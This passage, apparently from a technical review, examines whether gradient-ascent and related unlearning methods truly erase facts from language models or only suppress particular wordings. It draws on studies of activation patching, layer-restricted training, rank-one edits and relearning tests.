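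The depth measurement is also ambiguous. All three responses answer the same prompt, so they compete for probability. If R was the most likely alternative when ascent began, squeezing could have moved probability to R and away from C, even if U and C had no particular link. This could explain the order U, C, R, which ended with the refusals, but it is a less plausible explanation for the order U, R, C.

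Speed is another possible explanation. The main experiments suggest that models forget older material faster, so U may have fallen further in the two orders where it came first. Even with the same gradient overlap, a larger fall in U would bring a larger fall in C. Comparing C across the six models once U had fallen by the same amount in each would separate the depth of forgetting from its speed.

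Taken at face value, the two deep cases contradict the claim that gradient ascent always ends in a form-specific solution. They are consistent with a weaker form of the cheapest-perturbation argument, because the smallest change that suppresses U depends on the model's weights when unlearning starts. If U and C have similar gradients at those weights, the smallest change that suppresses U will also suppress C. Premise 3 would then be true of some models and false of others that had learned the same texts.

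This weaker version could explain any result after the fact, by saying that the smallest sufficient weight change was narrow when forgetting is superficial and broad when it is deep. To be useful, the argument has to predict before unlearning begins whether forgetting will be superficial or deep. Here it predicts that the gradients of U and C overlapped more in the two models that had learned U first. Yu and colleagues did not report gradient overlaps or the sizes of the weight changes, but testing this prediction would require only the six starting models and the 40 prompts.

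## Does the change sit near the output?

Premise 3 says that the smallest change that breaks a text is local, meaning it alters few of the model's computations, and that it sits near the output. The second claim doesn't follow from the fact that gradient ascent works on the model's output probabilities. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, sends an error signal from the output back through every layer, so gradient ascent can change any weight in the model.

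### Following the gradient back

Suppose the model is about to predict an answer token $y$ and its final vector is $h$. Ignoring a normalisation step, the logit of each token $t$ is $u_t \cdot h$, where $u_t$ is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

$$b = \sum_t p_t\, u_t - u_y.$$

This is the average of all the rows, weighted by probability, minus the answer's own row. Gradient ascent moves $h$ along $b$, away from the answer.

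Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an earlier layer's output affects the loss both directly, through the sum, and through the layers above it. The direct route carries $b$ back unchanged. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that $b$ therefore contributes to the gradient of every MLP in the model, not just the last.

As before, an MLP's output is $\sum_i c_i v_i$, with coefficients $c_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$. Let $b$ now stand for the whole error signal that reaches this output, including what comes back through later layers. One step of gradient ascent gives

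$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta\, c_i\, b, \qquad k_i \leftarrow k_i + \eta\, f'(x \cdot k_i)\,(v_i \cdot b)\, x.$$

Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". The step imprints the input on the keys by adding or subtracting copies of $x$, which changes how strongly the layer responds to similar inputs. It also shifts the value vectors along the error signal. Katz and colleagues describe ordinary training towards a new answer, which shifts the value vectors towards that answer's row in the unembedding matrix. Gradient ascent shifts them away from the old answer's row.

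To first order, the new value vectors raise the loss by $\eta \|c\|^2 \|b\|^2$ and the new keys raise it by $\eta \|x\|^2 \sum_i f'(x \cdot k_i)^2 (v_i \cdot b)^2$. For example, a layer might have two active neurons with coefficients of 2 and 1, and an error signal of length 1. The first value vector supports the answer ($v_1 \cdot b = -1$) and the second opposes it ($v_2 \cdot b = 0.5$). With $\|x\|^2 = 10$, $f' = 1$ and a step size of 0.05, the key update lowers the first coefficient from 2 to 1.5 and raises the second from 1 to 1.25. The keys account for 71% of the rise in the loss. If $\|x\|^2$ were 2, they would account for only a third. So whether a step works mainly through coefficients or through value vectors depends partly on the lengths of $x$ and $c$, which need not be related to where the model stores the fact.

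The same formulas describe carry-over within a layer. If another wording produces an input $x'$ and coefficients $c'$, the new value vectors change the layer's output in proportion to $c \cdot c'$, and the new keys change the coefficients in proportion to $x \cdot x'$. In late layers, two prompts that lead to "1947" probably have similar vectors, since the model has already computed the answer, whereas in early layers the vectors mostly reflect the words of the prompt. A late change should therefore carry over to new questions with the same answer tokens, as happened in the ORT results, and an early change should stay closer to the trained wording.

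A single step is also local in the sense that it changes each matrix along few directions. Each matrix's gradient is a sum of one product per token, so a 20-token sentence can change a matrix along at most 20 independent directions, out of thousands in a large model. Katz and colleagues tested 100 prompts on GPT2 and Llama2-7B models and found that, outside the last layer, the number of directions equalled the number of tokens in more than 98.5% of cases. However, a long run on many texts adds more directions, and Adam's rescaling removes the limit even for one step.

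They also tried skipping the backward pass and writing the new answer's unembedding row straight into one MLP's value matrix. On 1,000 facts, this worked about as well as leading editing methods for the exact prompt, but it did worse than one of them, ROME, on paraphrases and on leaving other facts unchanged. Using the answer token's row directly is therefore an easy way to get a change tied to one wording.

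### Where the weights change and where the effect appears

Much of the evidence for premise 3 comes from activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model or run into another to see which ones carry an effect. Patching can show where an effect appears without identifying the weights that cause it.

Suppose an early layer writes a feature of size 2 into the residual stream, and a neuron in a late MLP takes that value as its coefficient. The answer's logit is three times the coefficient, or 6. Unlearning halves the early weight, so the coefficient falls to 1 and the logit to 3. If we set the late coefficient back to 2, the logit returns to 6. The damage therefore appears to be in the late layer, although no weight in that layer has changed.

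This matters for the main early evidence, the experiments by Hong and colleagues. They took Llama2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B and made each unlearn ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games, using passages from pretraining data. They then restored parts of the unlearned models to their original state, in windows of five consecutive layers. Their recovery score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{difference from the original logits after restoration}}{\text{difference from the original logits before restoration}},$$

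where each difference is a mean squared error over the next 30 tokens of answers to questions about the concept. A score of 1 means that restoration brought the logits all the way back.

| Restored part | Recovery score | Score with the other parts held at their unlearned state |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.08 (Llama), 0.2 (OLMo) |
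| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best | Not applicable |

The result for value vectors is quite strong, even though restoring five of the 32 layers can undo only part of a change that covers the whole model. If the value vectors in all 32 layers had contributed equally and accounted for the whole effect, restoring five would have given a score of about 0.29. The actual score was several hundred times smaller.

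The coefficient result is harder to interpret because coefficients are activations, while value vectors are weights. The restored coefficients came from a run of the original model, in which every earlier layer was also intact. Copying them into a late layer therefore undoes the effect of earlier weight changes on that layer, as in the example with the halved weight.

In the first version of the experiment, restoring attention in one layer could also correct the coefficients in later layers. The stricter version, in the last column of the table, prevents this by holding the other parts at their unlearned state in that layer and all later ones. Restoring attention then recovers very little, so most of its earlier effect must have come through the later coefficients. But the restored coefficients still come from the original model, with all its earlier layers intact. The experiment therefore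 shows that unlearning takes effect through the last layers' coefficients, but not that it changed those layers' weights.

Swapping weights between the original and unlearned models would test this more directly. If premise 3 is right about location, the original model should stop producing the unlearned content when given the unlearned model's last three layers, and the unlearned model should produce it again when given the original's. A narrower test would restore only the late key matrices.

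The recovery score counts every token's logit equally, so it rises when restoration repairs general damage as well as when it recovers the fact. Because the score uses squared differences, at a score of 0.8 the typical logit is still 45% as far from its original value as it was before restoration.

Hong and colleagues also report a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the original and unlearned versions of the unembedding matrix. This is weak evidence against a change at the very end of the model. Llama2's unembedding matrix has 32,000 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary. If all rows were equally long and unlearning reversed one of them, the similarity over the whole matrix would still be 0.99994. Hong and colleagues note that such small changes might matter.

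These experiments used GradDiff and DPO rather than plain GA. In another test of those two methods and two versions of NPO, answers to unrelated questions became less like the original answers as forgetting increased. If late coefficients cause this, a change near the output can still affect unrelated answers.

### How much of the fact reaches the late layers?

Patching in the opposite direction avoids part of this problem. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy hidden vectors from the unlearned model into the original one and let the original's remaining layers finish the computation. If unlearning changed only the last layers, vectors from earlier layers should still carry the fact, and the original model should be able to use them.

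To set a scale, they first copy vectors from a model trained without the facts. Let $D_\ell$ be the resulting fall in the answer's average log-probability per token when they replace the vector at layer $\ell$, and $D'_\ell$ the fall when the vector comes from the unlearned model instead. The Unlearning Depth Score for one fact is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell D_\ell\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell D_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{D'_\ell}{D_\ell} \text{ limited to between 0 and 1},$$

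summed over the layers where $D_\ell$ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's vectors still carry the fact in full, and 1 means that they carry no more of it than the vectors of a model that never learned it.

In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 10% of the TOFU authors, GradDiff scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and SimNPO 0.739. All three fell below 0.77, the threshold that best separated models trained with the facts from models trained without them, so by this standard none of them erased the facts. Plain GA was not among the eight methods compared.

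GradDiff's score shows about half of the possible effect already present in the hidden vectors, but this doesn't necessarily contradict premise 3, because the score gives late layers more weight. In one worked example, the weight $D_\ell$ rises from 0.05 at layer 7 to 0.35 at layer 9, 1.30 at layer 13 and 1.71 at layer 15, the last of the model's 16 layers (counting from 0). If we estimate the missing layers by interpolation, the last three layers hold 59% of the total weight. A change that left the first 13 layers untouched and completely removed the fact from the last three would then score 0.59. If that example is typical, GradDiff's score could equally reflect a change confined to the last three layers or a half-complete change in all of them. Because the score is an average, we would need the scores for individual layers to tell which occurred.

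A method's depth also depends on its settings. Lee and colleagues first chose the best settings for each method without using the depth score. When they included the score, the learning rate they selected for NPO rose from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and NPO's depth score rose by 0.199, to about 0.82. NPO therefore falls on either side of the threshold depending on the learning rate.

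In the vector-copying experiment in *TULIP*, the model that had never learned the facts predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, presumably because much of an answer's wording is easy to guess. With a vector copied from the model that had learned the facts, it predicted 100% correctly. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between inputs, so a patch near the output for one question might be in the middle of the computation for another.

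This experiment used vectors from a model before unlearning, so it shows where answers form, not where GradDiff changes the weights. In a more direct test, the researchers calculated GradDiff's loss from the hidden vector at the layer where each answer had formed, instead of from the final output, so the error signal did not pass through the layers above. General ability rose from 0.80 to 0.94, the same as in a model retrained without the facts. Ordinary GradDiff apparently damages other answers largely by changing the layers that the model uses to read answers out. But both versions still decisively failed the forgetting test, and these results come from a single run.

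The study's sample answers also look like the result of an output-side patch. The correct answer to one question was the author's name, Hina Ameen. After GradDiff, the model answered "Hinaameer Ameen". After NPO, it answered "HinaAmeen", which drops only the space but changes the tokens. The model evidently still had the name but had lost one way of writing it.

Yang and colleagues give a different account of where suppression arises. After GradDiff on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, neurons that supported the correct answer lost influence only in the last layers, but the new inhibiting neurons appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Yang and colleagues interpret this as cutting the connections between tokens that the model needs to recall the fact.

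That is hard to reconcile with the small effect of attention in the stricter experiment by Hong and colleagues. The two studies used different models, and one tested multiple-choice questions while the other tested free-form answers. Their measures also differed, since multiplying a neuron's activation by a gradient estimates the effect of a small change to that neuron, whereas patching replaces the activation.

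Yang and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to vectors from intermediate layers, to check whether the correct answer scored higher than a random wrong one. By chance, it would do so half the time. After GradDiff, it did so only about 20% of the time, especially in layers 18 to 27. Scoring below chance requires some information about which answer is correct, so this looks more like suppression than erasure. The change begins well before the last two or three layers.

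Reading intermediate vectors this way can mislead, though. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, applying the unembedding matrix to a model's middle layers no longer produced the answer "historical fiction", and a score based on that method put erasure at 0.80. When they copied the same vectors into the original model, its later layers could still recover most of the answer, and the depth score was only 0.21. The vectors had changed but still held information that the later layers could use to recover the answer.

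### Large gradients in early layers

The clearest evidence against a change near the output comes from measurements of plain GA. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GA to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. At each step, they calculated the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the loss on a set of texts. They did this separately for groups of layers to estimate how much each group contributed to the change in the loss.

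The effect was much larger in the first 11 layers than in the middle 11 or the last 11. The input embeddings had almost no effect. The unembedding matrix had a large effect that, unlike the others, did not fade towards the end of training.

GA's objective is the forget loss with its sign flipped, so on the forget texts the dot product is minus the squared length of the loss gradient. Under the linear approximation, a layer's share of this quantity is therefore its share of the shortest change, by Euclidean length, that breaks the text. If the early layers account for most of it from the start, the shortest change is mostly near the input, and premise 3 is wrong about its location.

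The total effect started near zero and reached about $-350{,}000$, with the most extreme values between steps 20 and 40, when GA was also severely damaging texts it was supposed to leave alone. These figures are therefore better evidence about overtrained models than about runs that stop soon after breaking the forget texts. A large effect from the early layers also doesn't necessarily mean that those layers change in a meaningful way, because a small disturbance there can grow as it passes through the rest of the model.

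Still, Katz and colleagues found something similar without any overtraining. They took a single training step on each of 100 facts in GPT2-XL and measured the length of the error signal throughout the model. It was longest at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the prompt's last token in about the second quarter of the layers. Most other signals were close to zero. However, they were teaching new answers, not suppressing old ones, and the size of a weight update depends on the layer's input as well as on the error signal.

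Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, seem to contradict this. They also measured the gradient of the forget loss in each layer and found that it rose sharply in the last two. They doubted that these layers held more of the knowledge and attributed the rise to the layers' role in producing output.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured gradients. Guo and colleagues added up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, while the measure that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used for GA amounts to adding up the squares. Suppose one layer has a single gradient entry of 10 and another has 50 entries of 1. The first has the larger sum of squares, 100 to 50, but the second has the larger sum of absolute values, 50 to 10. Plain gradient steps would get more of their effect from the first layer, while steps that change every weight equally, like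 Adam's first, would get more from the second. So in the same model, the smallest change that achieves a given effect could act mainly through early layers if size means Euclidean length, and through late layers if it means the largest change to any single weight. The studies also used different models and data, so the choice of measure may not be the whole explanation.

### Training only some of the layers

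Guo and colleagues found that changing only the blocks of layers nearest the output did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget. If a small change near the output were enough to suppress a fact, this should have worked easily. Their method first runs GradDiff on the whole model. It then copies blocks of neighbouring layers from the result into the original model and runs GradDiff again on those blocks while freezing the rest. Choosing the blocks nearest the input worked slightly better than choosing those nearest the output, and spreading the choice evenly worked better still. The best results came from choosing blocks by the size of their gradients, but leaving out the ones containing the last two layers.

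This fits poorly with premise 3, but it isn't a clean test of where the smallest change lies. Each block learns to suppress answers inside the original model and is then put back into the unlearned model, where the other layers give it different inputs. A late patch that worked in the original model might not work there. The training also includes a retain set, so a late layer can't simply suppress the letter B in multiple-choice questions, because B is the right answer to many questions the model should still get right. It has to distinguish those questions from the ones to be forgotten, and perhaps earlier layers do this more easily.

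The full method gives better evidence that the choice of layers matters. In an experiment on the dates of twentieth-century events, GradDiff and the block method both reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy from about 60% to 25.9%. The researchers then retrained each model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. Accuracy rose to 68.3% after GradDiff but only to 36.0% after the block method, which took slightly less time to run. So the same type of loss left very different amounts of knowledge recoverable, depending on which layers had to produce the forgetting. This fits Guo and colleagues' idea that ordinary GradDiff creates "cover layers" that hide a fact from the output, although the comparison doesn't show that those layers are the last ones.

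Researchers can test every choice of layers in a small enough model. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) did this in *Behemoth* with a six-layer model of 31 million parameters, trained on artificial facts. Each fact linked a subject to one of 400 possible objects through one of six relationships. They edited facts by ordinary training on a new answer, which, unlike gradient ascent, specifies what the model should say instead.

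Training the MLP or the attention component of any single layer was enough to change one fact, so a small sufficient change can sit almost anywhere, at least in this model. Location mattered more for changing ten facts. Among the edits that succeeded, training the first or last MLP, or the last attention component, did the least damage to other facts.

One result suggests that training doesn't always find an easy patch near the output. Iofinova and Alistarh tried to make a model forget a whole relationship by training it to give the same answer for every subject. The model could have kept all its stored facts and learned only to output that answer whenever the relationship came up, which they expected to be a very light change. But accuracy on other facts fell from about 95% to between 70% and 80%, so training must have changed much more than the output for that relationship.

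A second dataset is more relevant to carry-over. Two of its relationships always matched, so the value of one determined the value of the other, rather like two wordings of the same fact. Iofinova and Alistarh made the model forget only the first relationship. When they trained all the weights, the first relationship disappeared almost entirely while the second remained almost intact. When they trained only some layers, the effect on the second relationship depended heavily on which layers they trained. It was less likely to change if training included the last layer's MLP, as premise 3 would suggest, but also if training included the first layer's attention component.

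An early change can therefore leave a linked fact intact, as a late one can. This weakens the case for including "near the output" in premise 3, because the conclusion that forgetting stays tied to one form doesn't need it. Early and late changes should leave different forms usable, so the surviving forms are evidence of where the change occurred in a given run.

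## Is erasing the fact really a larger change?

Premise 4 is that erasing a fact takes a much larger change to the weights than stopping the model from reproducing one text. So far "larger" has meant a greater Euclidean distance. Researchers also measure the number of weights that change, the rank of the change and the damage to the model's other behaviour, and a change that is larger by one of these measures is often smaller by another.

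### Four measures of size

The rank of a change to a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can move the matrix's output. A rank-one change has the form $\Delta = u v^\top$. For an input $x$, it adds the fixed vector $u$, scaled by the number $v \cdot x$, to the output. Doubling $u$ doubles the length of the change but leaves its rank at one, so a rank-one change can be arbitrarily long.

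The table compares three changes to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

| Change | Euclidean length | Weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to every entry | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Add 1 to a single entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.01 to each diagonal entry | 0.32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding 0.01 to every entry is the longest change and alters the most weights, but it has the lowest possible rank. The diagonal change is the shortest and has the highest possible rank.

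Damage also depends on the inputs. Adding 0.01 to every weight shifts each output by 0.01 times the sum of the input's entries. If the entries of each of the model's usual inputs summed to zero, this change would do no damage, even though it is the longest in the table.

In real models, too, a large change can leave most of the knowledge in place. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to every MLP weight of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving it a distance of about 404. Its accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. RMU, the method that scrambles activations, moved the same model a distance of only 26 and lowered that accuracy to 47.9%. So premise 4 can't be that a large change erases a fact, only that a small one doesn't.

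### Editing the fact-lookup layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues asked whether an edit carries over better when it targets the layers that retrieve a fact rather than the parts that most affect the output. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

They trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, in order to find the lookup layers for facts about athletes. Its accuracy rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they took the MLPs in those layers to be where the model retrieves the sport. For comparison, they also chose parts of the model by causal tracing and by a faster approximation called attribution patching, both of which more often picked later layers. They kept the number of trainable weights the same for each of these choices. They also ran edits that could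 change any weight in the model.

In the main task, they trained the model to give a wrong sport for each of 16 or 64 athletes. All the edits worked well on the training prompt. On multiple-choice questions, models with lookup edits gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with any other kind of edit. This advantage mostly disappeared when the task was to change the sport of every player of one sport to golf. In a third task, the team replaced 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact, a collection of general facts for testing edits, and the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple choice.

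These edits trained the model to give a replacement answer, so they mainly show how well a new answer carries over, and forgetting may not carry over equally well. The team also ran one unlearning task without a replacement answer, but it used the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the correct answer's probability, instead of GA. This loss pushes down the answer's logit in proportion to $p$, so the push fades as the answer becomes unlikely, while GA's push grows. They avoided GA because it drives probabilities below those of a model that never learned the fact.

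After the models unlearned every basketball player's sport, their multiple-choice accuracy was 11% with lookup edits, 20% with unrestricted edits, 77% with attribution patching and 85% with causal tracing. Guessing among the four sports would give 25%, so the models with lookup or unrestricted edits were avoiding the right answer. We wouldn't expect that from a model that had lost the fact. Because the forget set contained every basketball player, a model could do this by never answering "basketball", without lowering its accuracy on the athletes it was supposed to remember.

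Retraining gives better evidence about erasure. For the 16- and 64-athlete edits, Guo, Syed and colleagues retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after lookup edits and as much as 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. But unrestricted edits were competitive with lookup edits on this test, so the result counts against targeting the output more than it counts in favour of targeting lookup. (On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% after any edit, too little to separate the methods.)

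The study doesn't report how far each edit moved the weights, but its settings allow a rough comparison. In the 64-athlete task, the lookup and causal-tracing edits trained the same number of weights for the same number of steps, and the lookup edits used an equal or lower learning rate in all three models. The lookup edits were more robust, but they probably moved the weights no farther than the causal-tracing edits did, because AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step.

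A further experiment measured the size of a change by the number of weights it affected. The team trained a mask that sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, with a penalty on how many it zeroes. Bringing accuracy on the basketball prompt to zero took far fewer weights when the mask could only cover parts chosen by their effect on the output than when it could only cover lookup layers. This supports the argument, because the smallest edit that broke the trained prompt was not the one that removed the fact from other formats. But when the masks were the same size, only the effect of the lookup masks carried over to multiple choice. Robust removal therefore need not change more weights than a form-specific edit does, as long as those weights are in the lookup layers.

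The penalty pushes an unrestricted mask towards the smallest set of weights that will do, so the mask's location is also informative. On CounterFact, it covered 1.3% of the weights in the attention heads that extract the answer, but only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. It covered almost the same share, 0.12%, of the MLPs that help to extract the answer, and the number of masked weights was also similar to that in the lookup layers. The preference for extraction is therefore strong in attention and weak in the MLPs. The masks also did not differ significantly on CounterFact paraphrases, which ask for the answer in the original format, so the advantage of lookup masks has more to do with task format than with wording.

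### Redirecting a name

A small change that blocked a fact in every form would be stronger evidence against premise 4. Ye and colleagues try to make such a change with Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which makes a model treat one person's name as another's. To make it forget Stephen King, they redirect his name to Donald Trump's. The procedure has three steps and involves no gradient training.

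1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and record the MLP coefficients at the last token of the name, in one chosen layer. Their average is $k_f$.
2. Average the hidden vectors for King's name and for Trump's in the same layer, giving $h_f$ and $h_t$. The shift that turns one into the other is $R = h_t - h_f$.
3. Change the layer's matrix of value vectors so that $k_f$ produces the old output plus $R$, while leaving the outputs for ordinary text alone.

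For the last step, they collect coefficients from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and construct a projection $P$ onto the directions that those coefficients do not use. Their formula for the change simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{R\,(P k_f)^\top}{1 + \|P k_f\|^2}.$$

This edit has rank one, however long $R$ is. Its length is $\|R\|\,\|Pk_f\| / (1 + \|Pk_f\|^2)$, and it moves the output for King's name by a fraction $\|Pk_f\|^2 / (1 + \|Pk_f\|^2)$ of the intended shift. If $\|Pk_f\| = 3$, the edit achieves 90% of the shift with a length of $0.3\|R\|$. If $\|Pk_f\| = 1$, it achieves only half the shift, with a length of $0.5\|R\|$. So the distance needed for a given shift depends on how far the name's coefficients stand out from those of ordinary text, which the rank does not measure.

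ROCR takes 21 seconds per person and outperforms GA in every test format on Llama3 8B. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the drops on the forget and retain sets.

| Test | GA | ROCR |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 34.0 | 68.0 |
| Fill in the blank | 28.0 | 51.8 |
| Multiple choice | 11.7 | 21.4 |
| Spelled-out answer | 10.4 | 26.9 |

ROCR roughly doubles targeted forgetting in each format, but the differences between formats remain. For both methods, forgetting on multiple-choice questions is about a third of that on direct questions. ROCR's edit acts on the subject's name, not the answer tokens, so suppressed tokens can't explain the gap in its results. Perhaps the options in a multiple-choice question give the model other ways to identify the person.

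The edited model's answers suggest that it retrieves Trump's details in place of King's. Asked where King's family settled when he was 11, it placed "Stephen King (later known as Donald Trump)" in Queens, New York, and it named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel. The edit works best in fairly early layers, before the model has retrieved much about the person. It still works, though slightly less well, when Ye and colleagues use random noise instead of Trump's vector, so preventing the model from recognising the name seems to be enough.

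All of this could happen with the facts still in the model. The edit changes how one matrix in one layer responds to one name, and leaves every other layer's value vectors as they were. A question about "the author of *Carrie*" might avoid it entirely. The study doesn't report testing the model with descriptions that omit the name, or retraining it on a few facts about King to see whether the others return. Until someone runs such tests, ROCR looks like suppression at an early layer.

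It still counts against one version of premise 4, because a rank-one change suppressed the facts in several forms better than GA did. But the change is large if size is measured by damage. Redirecting King's name hides everything about him, which is far too much if only his birth year needs to be forgotten.

### Retraining on some of the facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure strictly. If unlearning erases the year the World Health Organization was founded, the resulting weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the year were 1949 instead of 1948. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ must be zero, where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure.

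Nobody can compute whether a large model's weights still hold a fact, so researchers test for it by retraining. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, unlearn all of them, then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and measure its accuracy on the rest. The retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if it gets them right again, the weights must still have held them after unlearning.

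They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using GradDiff, RMU and training on false answers. The facts came from three sets that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, a general-knowledge exam and hazardous science. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple choice. In every case, the unlearned model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates that figure somewhat, because guessing alone would score 25%. If the original scored 60%, for example, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 53%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores shows that the unlearned model would still have about 79% of the original's accuracy above chance.

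Stronger unlearning produced the more striking result for premise 4. When the team ran RMU so hard that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the event dates. Retraining also often recovered the facts after unlearning with no retain training. Judged by the damage they did, these runs went well past what was needed to suppress the facts, but they still didn't erase them. This doesn't prove that every change capable of erasing the facts is large, since the methods may have moved the weights in the wrong direction.

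A fourth dataset gave the opposite result for GradDiff. It paired random names with random birth years, which the model learned through fine-tuning. After GradDiff and retraining, the model reached less than 35% of the original's accuracy on held-out birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays could score up to 31% after the same retraining, so GradDiff seems to have left almost nothing to recover.

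The reason may be geometric. The model from before fine-tuning doesn't know the birthdays, and it lies close to the fine-tuned one. The smallest change that erases all the birthdays is therefore no larger than the distance between the two. There is no such nearby model for a fact that the model learned in the middle of pretraining and has built on since. Premise 4 may therefore hold for pretrained facts but not for facts learned in a short fine-tuning run. Much of the evidence about unlearning comes from TOFU, whose facts about invented authors are learned in a short fine-tuning run.

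But a fact from fine-tuning can also survive. Deeb and Roger deliberately built an output-side patch by teaching a model birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them while training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought the unlearned ones back to 83%. Unlearning had not changed the early layers, so the facts had to still be there. The two researchers acknowledge that their test could miss surviving facts if unlearning hid each one in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might then not expose the rest.

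Later work has mostly agreed about pretrained facts. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and LLMU, the latter built on gradient ascent. Simply rephrasing a question or adding five worked examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, relearning raised Yi-6B's score from zero after gradient ascent to 78.2, almost its original score. It also returned the model's internal representations of the forget texts almost to where they had been. Prompting and jailbreaks did not restore the knowledge.

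In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues distinguish suppression from erasure more sharply. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second one on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

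A model can therefore match the right behaviour almost perfectly and still retain what it was supposed to lose. This supports the claim that erasure requires more than suppressing every form, at least for something as broad as a language. But faster relearning doesn't prove that specific Korean facts survived, since the weights might only have kept structures that help the model relearn Korean.

### Does a longer change erase more?

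If erasure requires a large change, models that move further during unlearning should be harder to restore. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that a greater distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted stronger resistance to restoration in image classifiers. Training unlearned classifiers on retained images alone raised their accuracy on forgotten images from about 50% to nearly 100%, whereas a model retrained from scratch without those images stayed at 50%.

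*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models trained to stop producing toxic text. Its method changed the weights much more than NPO or DPO did, and was more resistant to relearning. All three methods changed later layers more than earlier ones, which fits premise 3.

Lee, Foote and colleagues varied the size of the change deliberately. They started from a model whose unwanted ability they had already suppressed, with weights $\theta$, and replaced these with

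$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ was usually 0.1. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. With so little noise, the damage is mostly shrinkage, and its length is roughly $\alpha$ times that of the whole weight vector. Resistance to relearning rose with $\alpha$, almost in proportion for Korean. For multiplication and division, it improved meaningfully only once $\alpha$ reached 0.55.

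This is perhaps the best experimental support for premise 4, because the researchers controlled the size of the damage. But scrambling more than half of a network is an imprecise way to remove one ability, so the result gives only an upper limit on the size of the change needed for erasure. A well-aimed change could be far smaller.

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring the distances that premise 4 is about. They unlearned TOFU authors with several methods and recorded how far each moved the weights. They scored forgetting by extraction strength, which is high if the model needs only a short opening of an answer to reproduce the rest. Then they retrained each model on retained texts, forgotten texts or both. These are their averages for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

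| Method | Distance from original | Extraction strength | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.36 | 0.120 | 0.230 |
| GradDiff | 0.94 | 0.195 | 0.267 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.082 | 0.106 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.054 | 0.284 |
| Pruning | 182 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| Retrained without the authors | Not reported | 0.064 | 0.016 |

The paper's own pruning method sets to zero a small share of the MLP weights that matter more for the forget texts than for retained ones. It moved the model more than a hundred times as far as GA and was the hardest to reverse, but the pruned model scored lower on retained abilities (0.50, compared with 0.66 for the retrained model).

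Among the other methods, the distance the weights moved is a weak predictor of how much retraining brings back. NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but retraining brought back nearly three times as much after RMU. Across 30 models that still worked properly, the rank correlation between distance and the rise after retraining on both kinds of text was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models whose weights moved farther always recovered less. Without the team's own pruning method, the correlation was −0.10. A measure of whether the change fell on weights that matter for the forget texts and not for the retained ones correlated much more strongly, at −0.78 with the pruning method and −0.74 without it.

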